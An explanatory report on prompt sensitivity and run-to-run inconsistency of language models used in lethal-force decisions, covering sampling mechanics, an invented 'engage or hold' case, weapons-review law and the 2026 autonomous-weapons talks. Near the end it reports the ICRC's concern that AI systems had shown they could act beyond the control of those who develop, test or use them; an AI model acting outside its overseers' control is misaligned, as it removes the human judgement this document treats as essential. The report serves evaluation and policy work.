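# Prompt Sensitivity and Run-to-Run Inconsistency of Language Models in Decisions on Lethal Force

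## How a language model reaches a decision and what can change it

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. The continuation may be a summary, a translation or a recommendation. The same model can give different recommendations on the same case when someone sends an identical prompt twice, rewords it, or presents the same facts with a different slant. This variation is a nuisance in most uses, but it is more serious when the recommendation is about whether to fire a weapon.

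Armed forces already use language models for analysis and planning. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon runs commercial models on classified systems and that users of Maven, its battle-management software, work with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US programmes in which language models draft plans and propose courses of action. Admiral Brad Cooper has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). But the closer a model's answer comes to that decision, the less time people have to notice that running the model again would have produced a different answer.

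### From prompt to answer

The prompt is usually longer than what the user typed and can include standing instructions, earlier messages and documents that the software has fetched. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from one run to the next, describes how the system processes this text. The software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the whole sequence, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A higher score means that the token is more likely to come next. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at the end of the prompt use every earlier position, so a change anywhere in the prompt, even one that a human reader would overlook, can change the scores used to choose the answer.

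A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next token. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service model with four candidate tokens, which score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1 the leading token has a probability of about 64%. Halving the temperature raises that to 87%, and doubling it lowers it to 45%. The scores are the same throughout, and only the spread of the probabilities changes.

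Next the software picks a token. Usually it samples, drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary because a server processes many requests together and the grouping can shift the scores slightly. The software adds the chosen token to the prompt, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the text is complete. Since every token becomes input for the ones after it, an early difference can grow. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, the reasoning is also sampled token by token, so one different word near its start can lead to a different answer.

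The model's output is only text until a person acts on it or software converts it into an action, a step that programmers call parsing. In the customer-service example, the model writes a short structured line that names a tool. One tool looks up an order and another passes the dispute to a human, and the lines that name them differ by a few tokens. "Engage" and "hold" differ just as little as text, but their consequences are much further apart. In a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision that a person formally takes, an officer reads the word. In an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated, the software would act on the word directly. Someone also has to set the parsing rules in advance for a reply such as "hold unless the object is a launcher", and two reasonable programmers could set them differently.

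### An invented case

This example and its numbers are invented. A truck carrying a tube-shaped object stops near a clinic. The tube could be a mortar barrel or a length of drainpipe, and nobody has established which. The prompt describes the scene and instructs the model to answer "engage" or "hold". An operator sends one version, wording A, twenty times, and the model answers "hold" in 17 runs and "engage" in 3. The operator then sends wording B, which contains the same facts in another order, twenty times, and the model answers "hold" in 6 runs and "engage" in 14.

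We can calculate the gap between the two scores from these counts if we make the simplifying assumptions that the runs took place at temperature 1 and that a single token settles the answer. Under wording A, the score for "hold" then exceeds the score for "engage" by about 1.73, the natural logarithm of 0.85/0.15. Under wording B, the score for "engage" is higher by about 0.85. From these gaps, the formula gives the share of "hold" answers at any other temperature.

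| Temperature | "Hold" under wording A | "Hold" under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 40% |
| 1 | 85% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 16% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

As the temperature falls, repeated runs of the same wording agree more often, while runs of the two different wordings agree less often. At zero, leaving aside the small server effects, wording A always produces "hold" and wording B always produces "engage". An operator who tested only one wording would conclude that the model was perfectly stable. Real models that reason at length before answering will not follow the arithmetic so neatly, but the example shows why sampling and wording need separate tests.

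### Three sources of change, and a change that ought to happen

Run-to-run inconsistency means that the same model gives different decisions when it receives exactly the same prompt. In the truck case, it accounts for the 3 "engage" answers under wording A. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate, but if it were 85%, two officers who each sent wording A once would get conflicting answers about one time in four. With wording B, they would get conflicting answers 42% of the time. A system that fetches the latest map or message log before each run builds a new prompt each time, so, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, the second run does not repeat the first.

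Prompt sensitivity means that a model's decisions change when the prompt is reworded, laid out differently, or lists the options in another order ("hold or engage" instead of "engage or hold"), even though the facts and the question stay the same. The gap between wordings A and B is an example. If one officer sent A and the other sent B, they would get conflicting answers 64% of the time, far more often than sampling alone would cause if both sent the same wording.

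A framing effect is a change in the decision caused by how the same facts are presented, or by an added sentence that should not bear on the decision. For example, one version of the truck prompt might give the chance of killing a civilian as 20%, while another gives the chance of killing no civilian as 80%. Someone might also add that the operator's shift ends in ten minutes. Neither edit gives the model a reason to answer differently. The boundary between framing effects and prompt sensitivity is not sharp, since moving the clinic to the first sentence changes the order of the facts and perhaps also their emphasis. In the truck case, a change of order alone counts as a change of wording.

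All of this differs from proper sensitivity, which means changing the answer when a relevant fact changes. Suppose a drone passes over again and its camera shows two porters carrying the tube, plainly an oxygen cylinder, into the clinic. The answer should now be "hold" in every run and under every wording. A model that kept giving its earlier mix of answers would be defective, and so would one that had answered "engage" in all twenty runs and still did. Stability alone is therefore a poor target, because a program that prints "hold" whatever the prompt contains is perfectly stable but useless to anyone who needs a judgement.

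Anyone testing a model therefore has to decide beforehand which differences between prompts are relevant, which is difficult. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase each test question and discarded paraphrases too close to the original. They then used a language model to check that each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate program to check that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs, and their agreement that the two questions asked the same thing ranged from 92% to 98% across the sets of questions. A few pairs may thus have differed in meaning even after filtering, so some of what looks like prompt sensitivity may be a correct response to a changed question. Equivalence is likely to be harder to establish for targeting reports than for these trivia and mathematics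 questions, because "near a clinic" and "beside a clinic" might call for different answers.

### Consistency and correctness

Consistency is whether a model's answers agree with one another, which is separate from whether they are correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed when a task is repeated several times. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. The truck case scores 0.49 under wording A and 0.16 under wording B whether "hold" or "engage" is the right answer, because swapping successes and failures doesn't change the square.

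A model can therefore be consistent and wrong. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three language models on picking out the genes that met a statistical threshold. Repeated runs typically produced identical lists, but some of these stable lists agreed little or not at all with a conventional statistical analysis. The lists with no agreement were either empty or contained only wrong genes. In the truck example, a model could similarly answer "engage" in all twenty runs when the people it is judging are porters carrying in their cylinder.

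Rewording questions can also change a model's individual answers while leaving its overall accuracy almost the same. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models with deterministic decoding, which removes random variation. On a set of questions built around common misconceptions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 52.3% correctly in the original wording and 52.7% when they took its most frequent result across all the wordings of each question. For 16% of the questions, the most frequent result differed from the original one, and for 31% the wordings did not all lead to the same result. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the study includes no OpenAI model later than GPT-4.1, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems, but the same cancelling can happen with any model. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, some as recent as mid-2026, and still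 found only modest outcome consistency on web-research and customer-service tasks.

Consistency and correctness are related, but not always in the same direction. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models attempted the same tasks repeatedly. When the runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82–87% of the answers were correct, compared with 41–65% when they followed four or more. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that among larger models, the more accurate ones also gave more consistent answers across paraphrases (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51), possibly because a weak model repeats one wrong answer however the question is phrased. Disagreement between runs is therefore a fair reason to doubt an answer, but agreement is a weaker reason to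 trust one, especially if nobody has checked the model's correctness on the kind of case at hand.

Reliability, meaning how often a system does what it should under stated conditions, depends first on correctness, but the pattern of failures also matters. Suppose two models are each right in 90% of runs over a hundred cases, but one fails the same ten cases every time, for an outcome consistency of 1, while the other fails every case one time in ten, for a score of 0.64. If testers can find the first model's ten bad cases and describe what they have in common, a commander can forbid its use on similar cases. The commander can't write such a rule for the second model, because its failures could occur in any case. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that a 90% success rate may be good enough for software that assists a person, but not for software that acts alone, if nobody can tell in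 advance which tasks it will get wrong.

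## What weapons reviews and commanders require

Armed forces set some of the limits on a weapon's use through a weapons review, a legal examination the state carries out before its forces receive a new weapon. The reviewer has to know what the weapon will do in the conditions where soldiers will use it, and the commander who orders an attack needs much of the same knowledge. A language model makes both jobs harder if its decisions change between runs or when the prompt is reworded. The legal texts don't state what percentage of variation is acceptable, so much depends on how reviewers and commanders apply them.

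### Article 36 and the states it binds

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this phrase requires reviewers to block weapons that would always be unlawful and restrict those that would be unlawful only in some situations. Language models will mostly fall into the second group, since the same model may be harmless when it summarises weather reports and dangerous when it picks targets.

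More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 states were known to conduct reviews. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol. The United States still reviews weapons as a matter of policy, but denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel also reviews weapons and has called reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare, without accepting that it has a legal duty to conduct them.

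Customary international law can bind a state that has not signed the relevant treaty. It arises when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Those who think Article 36 has become custom point to the large number of parties and to an earlier review duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Buchan objects that most parties apparently do not carry out the reviews they promised, and that the practice of states outside the treaty, which counts heavily in identifying custom, gives little support. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Lieber Institute, 2025) finds scholars divided and some evidence for a narrower customary duty. It is therefore unsafe to assume that the whole of Article 36 binds a state outside the protocol.

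The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives a similar duty to review weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges every state to respect international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and to ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that a state must check a weapon before fielding it, but he considers the Article 1 duty narrower than Article 36, which already applies while a weapon is under study and covers every rule of international law that binds the state. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, the weapons law specialists Goussac and Liivoja stress that Article 1 is broader in one respect, because its wording is not confined to weapons or to the period before use. It therefore suits software whose behaviour may change after soldiers start using it.

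### Whether a language model needs a review

Lawyers generally understand a weapon to be an instrument that armed forces can use to conduct attacks, and many states extend the term to weapon systems. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying an incoming missile to intercepting it. By the same reasoning, a language model whose "engage" output goes straight to a launcher would be part of the weapon, and a weapons review would have to cover it.

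The harder case is a decision-support system, where a person decides whether to act on the model's answer. Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. Following an established definition, Buchan takes these to include equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself. He applies this to three Israeli systems, relying on press and human-rights accounts of how they work. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Analysts check the suggestions of Lavender and Gospel, and officers make the final decisions. Buchan still considers all three systems means of warfare that need review, because they help determine whom and what the army attacks. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

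The United States takes a narrower approach and reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A model on an officer's screen would then need a legal review only if it counted as an integral element of a weapon system. A 1979 US Army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limited the components of a weapon system to those with a direct injuring or damaging effect, and software that only gives advice would be unlikely to meet that test. The Netherlands and Switzerland have described a broader boundary, under which lawyers reviewing a missile must also consider a targeting sensor that is a critical part of the missile system.

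In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja warn against letting these definitions decide the matter. They favour a functional approach, proposed by the lawyer Damian Copeland, in which reviewers ask whether international law regulates what the software does. It plainly regulates the choice between "engage" and "hold". The functional view fits language models better than the narrow one, because a model's tendency to change its answer is the same whether the answer goes to an officer or to a launcher. A state can also apply the functional view as policy without first settling what "means" covers. There is a practical argument for the narrow view, since almost any staff software influences attacks somehow and few states are known to review even their weapons.

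A state that buys a commercial model is still responsible for reviewing it. In its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the ICRC insists that a purchasing state must conduct its own review and may not simply rely on the manufacturer's view or another state's. Vestner and Borgesano add that software developed for civilian purposes should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. This matters for language models because private companies mostly build them for a general market. Goussac and Liivoja point out that these companies often hold the test data and expertise a reviewer needs, and that trade secrets, liability concerns and military classification can keep companies and states from sharing what they know.

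### From expected use to conditions

Article 36 prescribes no method, and a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser can conduct the review. Buchan doubts that a commander with a legal adviser can adequately review complex AI, because officers in the field may lack both the technical knowledge and access to people who have it. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

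A weapons review of a language model has to cover ordinary variation in prompts, because that variation is part of expected use. Tired officers will describe the same truck in different words, and software that assembles prompts from sensor reports will put the facts in different orders. An officer who keeps rewording the question until the model answers "engage", however, is misusing it. A test that uses one carefully polished prompt would examine a situation that seldom occurs in practice, unless the armed force fixes the wording and prevents changes.

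The reviewer then looks for a rule that specifically prohibits or restricts the weapon. No treaty yet prohibits or restricts autonomous weapons as a class, so the reviewer relies mostly on the general rules. One of them forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which has little to do with a model's stability. Another forbids indiscriminate weapons, meaning those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit to one. A model that makes the wrong choice in some runs is probably not indiscriminate for that reason alone, since every weapon sometimes misses, but a model whose choices bore no relation to whether the target was military would be.

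Three further rules govern individual attacks. Distinction requires the attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require the attacker to do everything feasible to reduce civilian harm, even when that harm would not be excessive. Commanders have traditionally applied these rules on the spot to the facts of each attack, so a weapons review could largely leave the matter to them. Vestner and Borgesano argue that this is no longer possible when the system itself makes the assessment, and that the review must then test how well the system does so. Buchan argues more broadly that the reviewer should ask whether the system makes it harder for commanders to comply with the rules.

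The review extends beyond the law of war. For example, Buchan would have lawyers check whether a surveillance system violates the right to privacy. But the review assesses only legality, so a system that passes may still be inefficient, unethical or not worth its price. A ministry can reject an unstable model on any of those grounds without finding it illegal.

Reviews of AI have the most trouble with evidence. Reviewers of ordinary weapons can use test results on accuracy and error rates, along with computer models and technical specifications. Buchan lists several reasons why reviewers can learn less from similar results for AI. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good record in tests "may be more luck than judgement". If the training data is incomplete or biased, the system may behave unpredictably in new surroundings. A system that continues to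 learn can develop new behaviour after testing. An enemy can also tamper with the system, or make a school bus look like a military transport vehicle.

Buchan concludes that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive tasks or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may find that the armed force cannot lawfully use the system at all. Buchan's remedy is proportionate to the doubt, since a reviewer who lacks an explanation can begin by narrowing the system's use. The standard is still demanding, and one could object that commanders also rely on soldiers whose reasoning no one can inspect.

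Conditions on use are therefore the most useful product of many reviews. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes well between combatants and civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that keeps the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. The checklist works because a commander can see the weather and knows the speed. A language model's decision, however, may depend on whether the word "clinic" appears in the first or last sentence of the prompt, and the commander may never see the prompt. Even someone who did see it would not know which wording to avoid unless testers had found out. A condition such as "use only when the prompt is well phrased" would therefore be worthless, but people could at least check a condition such as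 "use only with this template, on these kinds of target, with this version of the model".

### When an update calls for another review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, but an existing weapon can count as new if it changes enough. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. A state must conduct another review if it modifies software that defended its own networks to pursue attackers onto theirs, but not if it makes a drone lighter to save fuel. Vestner and Borgesano propose a similar test from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, which separates "significant changes" from minor ones that do not alter operational effects. Australia goes further and plans to extend reviews of autonomous weapons across the weapons' whole life. Britain has stated that any change in a system's use or capability will lead to further review.

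These tests are difficult to apply to a language model, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. A supplier may describe a new version as the same product with a few improvements, and the armed force may keep using it for the same task, even though its answers in borderline cases have shifted from "hold" to "engage". Adding a sentence to the standing instructions could cause the same shift. Goussac and Liivoja note that developers increasingly deliver military AI as a service that they update and retrain while it is in use, which leaves open when a modification makes it new enough to review. A practical answer would be to rerun the tests behind the original approval after each change to the model, the instructions or the surrounding software, and to repeat the legal review if the results change. The reviewer would have to state in advance how large a change in the results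 counts as material.

### Why a commander has to foresee the effects

Legal writers often mention reliability and predictability together. Reliability is how often a system does what it should, while predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in the conditions of use. Goussac and Liivoja connect the two, observing that a reviewer has to foresee a system's effects in normal use, which is difficult when its performance is opaque or brittle. A system is brittle if it performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data.

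The law does not require certainty about every outcome. A howitzer crew cannot say exactly where the next shell will land, but they know from trials how widely the shells scatter, and a commander can use that knowledge to keep fire away from a clinic. Run-to-run inconsistency might be acceptable on similar terms if testers had measured it for the kind of case at hand and it stayed the same in the field. Prompt sensitivity fits the comparison less well, because it is as if the scatter depended on the handwriting in the fire order. A commander who knew that the handwriting affected the scatter, but not how, could not work out a safe distance.

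In a speech on autonomous weapons, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric asked how a user can determine that an attack will not cause excessive civilian harm without knowing exactly what, where or when the weapon will strike (Spoljaric, 2024, *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*). Proportionality compares the civilian harm a commander expects with the military advantage the commander anticipates, and both are forecasts. Precautions also require a forecast, because a commander needs some idea of when an attack will come and what it will hit to postpone it until fewer civilians are nearby or to choose a less destructive munition.

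The invented truck case shows how instability undermines the forecast. The model answered "engage" in 15% of runs under wording A and 70% under wording B. Suppose an officer activates an autonomous weapon that uses this model on a road where ten similar trucks will pass that morning, and the rates from those small samples hold. The officer should expect one or two attacks if the software describes the trucks as in wording A, and seven if it describes them as in wording B. If the software composes the description itself, the officer has no sound basis for choosing between these figures. The officer can then estimate only within very wide limits how many people near the clinic might be hurt, and cannot determine whether waiting an hour would help.

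An officer using a decision-support system sees the recommendation before anyone fires, so she has to judge how much weight it deserves rather than predict what it will be. The word "engage" looks the same on the screen whether the model would repeat it in 99 runs out of 100 or in 55. In an example from Buchan, a soldier who fires into dense woodland because she hears rustling probably commits an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence reports of an attack planned from that woodland, the same shot is probably not indiscriminate. The difference is what she had good reason to believe. An officer who acts on a model's answer without evidence of how the model behaves in such cases is closer to the first situation, unless other information supports the attack.

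This is why Buchan calls the review a "dyadic process", in which reviewers not only approve or reject a technology but also inform commanders how they can use it lawfully. For Where's Daddy?, he argues that reviewers must warn commanders of the risk of excessive harm in homes, require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and remind them to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. Participants in a 2023 expert meeting at the University of Queensland likewise thought that users and their legal advisers needed to know the conditions for which a reviewer had assessed a weapon. For a language model, such guidance would have to include the model version, the kinds of cases and wordings tested, and how often the decisions changed.

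States usually keep their reviews secret, often for legitimate security reasons, and Buchan acknowledges that this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how rigorous the reviews are. The information must still reach the commanders who need it to foresee what a weapon will do.

### What the United States demands of testing and commanders

The United States has a separate policy for these weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the system in realistic conditions. The results must give sufficient confidence that the system will function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy, keep its attacks within the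 time, area and other limits its commander intended, and be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. A system that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or prompt its operator for further input.

The directive also requires commanders, and anyone else who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon, to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Changes after the initial operational tests require further testing, including checks that the safety features still work. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon can revise the directive without legislation, so readers who rely on it may want to check for a later version.

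The phrase "function as anticipated" is a useful starting point for testing a language model because it requires someone to write down the anticipated behaviour first. For the truck near the clinic, the model might be expected to answer "hold" in nearly every run, under any reasonable wording of the prompt, until someone has identified the tube. Without such a statement, testers can report how often the model's answers vary but not whether it passed.

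### The absence of a numerical threshold

Neither Article 36 nor the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 sets a maximum error rate. The ICRC's guide directs reviewers to evidence about a weapon's accuracy and reliability, but sets no minimum for either. In its 2021 position, the ICRC proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal has no numerical test, so what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgment.

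A single maximum error rate would be too strict in some situations and too lax in others. A rate that is tolerable when a ship defends itself against missiles far from land may be intolerable in a town, and proportionality depends on the harm relative to the military advantage, which differs from one attack to the next. A maximum rate would also require a definition of which cases count, and a developer could meet almost any limit by choosing easy ones.

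No international standard sets how consistent a model must be, so a supplier can't claim certified compliance with one. The reviewer has to choose a tolerable rate of inconsistency for the intended use and defend it. The claim that a model is stable has no legal content until someone specifies how often its decision may change, over which cases and wordings, and how often a change may lead to an unlawful attack. Two states can examine the same test results and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the law. The tolerable rate also determines how many trials the testers need, so they should agree on it before they begin.

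### The 2026 talks and the case for existing law

States have tried to agree on something more specific under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts worked on autonomous weapons for three years and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but leaves open whether it would be legally binding.

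The experts' drafts were fairly explicit about performance. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep two paragraphs of the draft. These required that systems be tested in realistic and varied operational environments, and that their functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". The word "adequately" was contentious. In a United Nations transcript of the September debate, one speaker wanted a word like it before "predictable" and "explainable", arguing that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within the law. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped.

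When the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted text, he described its risk measures differently. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, they rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He gave no figure for performance. The earlier draft is not the agreed text, and the difference in wording could matter. People may understand that a language model's decisions vary with wording, and even know by how much on average, without being able to foresee its decision in the next case. A loose reading of "understood" would allow such a system. A stricter reading is also possible, because the requirement covers the weapons' anticipated effects.

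In a United Nations transcript from shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the group's working description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. Delegations had proposed using a system's intended purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt those proposals. On this understanding, a state could not exclude a weapon from the description merely because the language model inside it was originally a writing assistant.

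The treaty's Seventh Review Conference took up the report in Geneva in November. It ended on 21 November with an agreement to continue talks for two more years, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. They agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The conference president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, though some press reports described the agreement as opening formal negotiations. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that the experts will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. It also reported that more than 95 countries had expressed support for a treaty during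 the conference, as counted by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The ICRC regretted that states did not reach consensus on negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Anews reported from Geneva that the organisation again urged states to adopt a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports the ICRC as saying that concern had grown during 2026 as AI systems showed they could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them.

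Russia, the United States and Israel were the main opponents of committing to binding rules. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia argued that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody has made a convincing case for additional prohibitions, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons can comply with the law better and so reduce harm. Türkiye joined the consensus on the experts' report only on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations. It interprets "must" in the text as reflecting duties a state already has, and holds that each state conducts its legal reviews according to its own obligations.

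This case has some merit. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions contain no exception for software, and a new treaty would not make a model's decisions more consistent. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would also require judging how much unpredictability is too much, as reviewers already must. However, Russia's point about reducing harm is a claim about performance that only tests can support. Leaving the form of control to each state also invites the problem Austria raised, a patchwork of national interpretations. Goussac and Liivoja take a position between the two camps. They regard national reviews as essential, but as a procedure for applying existing standards, which cannot settle what the standards for military AI should be.

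Even if existing law is sufficient, it requires a commander to make a reasonable forecast of civilian harm and, for parties to the protocol, a reviewer to determine whether normal use of a language model would be lawful. Neither can do so without knowing how the model's decisions vary. A state that opposes new rules therefore still needs the test results and has to decide for itself how much variation is too much.

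## Testing the same prompt many times

The simplest test of stability is to send a model the same prompt many times and count how often it makes each decision. Because the prompt never changes, any disagreement between runs is run-to-run inconsistency. The amount depends on settings the operator chooses and on how the server carries out its arithmetic, which the operator usually cannot see.

### How the settings change the counts

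Dividing every token's score by the temperature T has a simple effect when a single token decides between two answers. It raises the odds to a power:

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T).

Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds, and doubling it takes their square root. In the invented truck case, the odds of "hold" under wording A are about 5.7 to 1 at temperature 1, 32 to 1 at 0.5 and 2.4 to 1 at 2. These odds correspond to the earlier shares of 85%, 97% and 70%. If a supplier tests the model at 0.5 and an armed force runs it at 1, the force will see "engage" in 15% of runs, compared with 3% in the supplier's tests.

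Another setting, top-p, can hide the variation altogether. The software keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a set total, and discards the rest. Yuan, Li and colleagues used a total of 0.95 for the sampling experiments in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), a study of why model outputs are hard to reproduce. With that value and a temperature of 0.5, the truck model would never answer "engage", because "hold" alone has a probability above 95%. A tester who saw only the unanimous answers would not know that a setting had produced them.

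Some models do not let users set the temperature. Rabanser and colleagues could not set it for the models in their study that reason before answering, so they ran those models at each provider's default.

### Why temperature zero still varies

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so identical scores would produce identical text. But the scores can differ slightly between runs because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and the computer rounds anything in between.

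Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first and then adds 1, it gets 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, it rounds the sum down to 1, then adds 0.0027 and rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same answer for these three numbers.

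The order changes because a graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then combines them. Servers process requests together in batches to use the hardware efficiently, and the size of the batch can affect how the processor splits the sum. A request may therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the system. Rabanser and colleagues, who cite He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) for this explanation, also list the scheduling of parallel operations as a cause. Some serving software aims for batch invariance, which means that a request gets the same result whatever other requests the server processes with it.

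A tiny change in the scores visibly affects the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question twice at temperature zero. Where the answers first differed, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software chose the more probable token each time, so each run then continued from a different text.

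In the truck case under wording A, rounding is much too small to change the model's choice between "hold" and "engage" if it answers immediately. Rounding is more likely to change the answer if the model reasons first, because it can tip a near-tie between "could" and "may" in the second sentence and so start a line of reasoning that ends in "engage".

### The size of the numerical effect

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on four small open models, two of which reason before they answer. At temperature zero, they gave each model the same questions under 12 hardware arrangements, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They then calculated the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the arrangements, which would be zero if the hardware made no difference. The standard deviations for two sets of mathematics problems,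 in percentage points, were as follows.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasons first) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasons first) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9-point figure should be read with caution because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the spread in BF16 was never above 1.6 points. Accuracy can hide changes in individual answers, so answer length better indicates how far the texts diverged. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of a typical answer had a standard deviation across the arrangements of about 9,200 tokens for the first reasoning model, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5.

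For an armed force, this means a model may behave differently on a headquarters server than on a smaller computer in the field, even with the same prompt and settings. The difference may not be large for a targeting decision. The models tested had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and rounding errors have more chances to change the result of a long mathematical derivation than of a short judgement.

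Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities varied between runs. They asked four models that fit on a single processor ten randomly chosen exam questions, each batched with up to 15 others. They stopped comparing runs where the texts diverged, so that every comparison had the same preceding text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less, and the pattern was similar for all four models. The truck model's 85% falls in the range that varied noticeably, so server effects would slightly shift the odds even when the operator samples at temperature 1.

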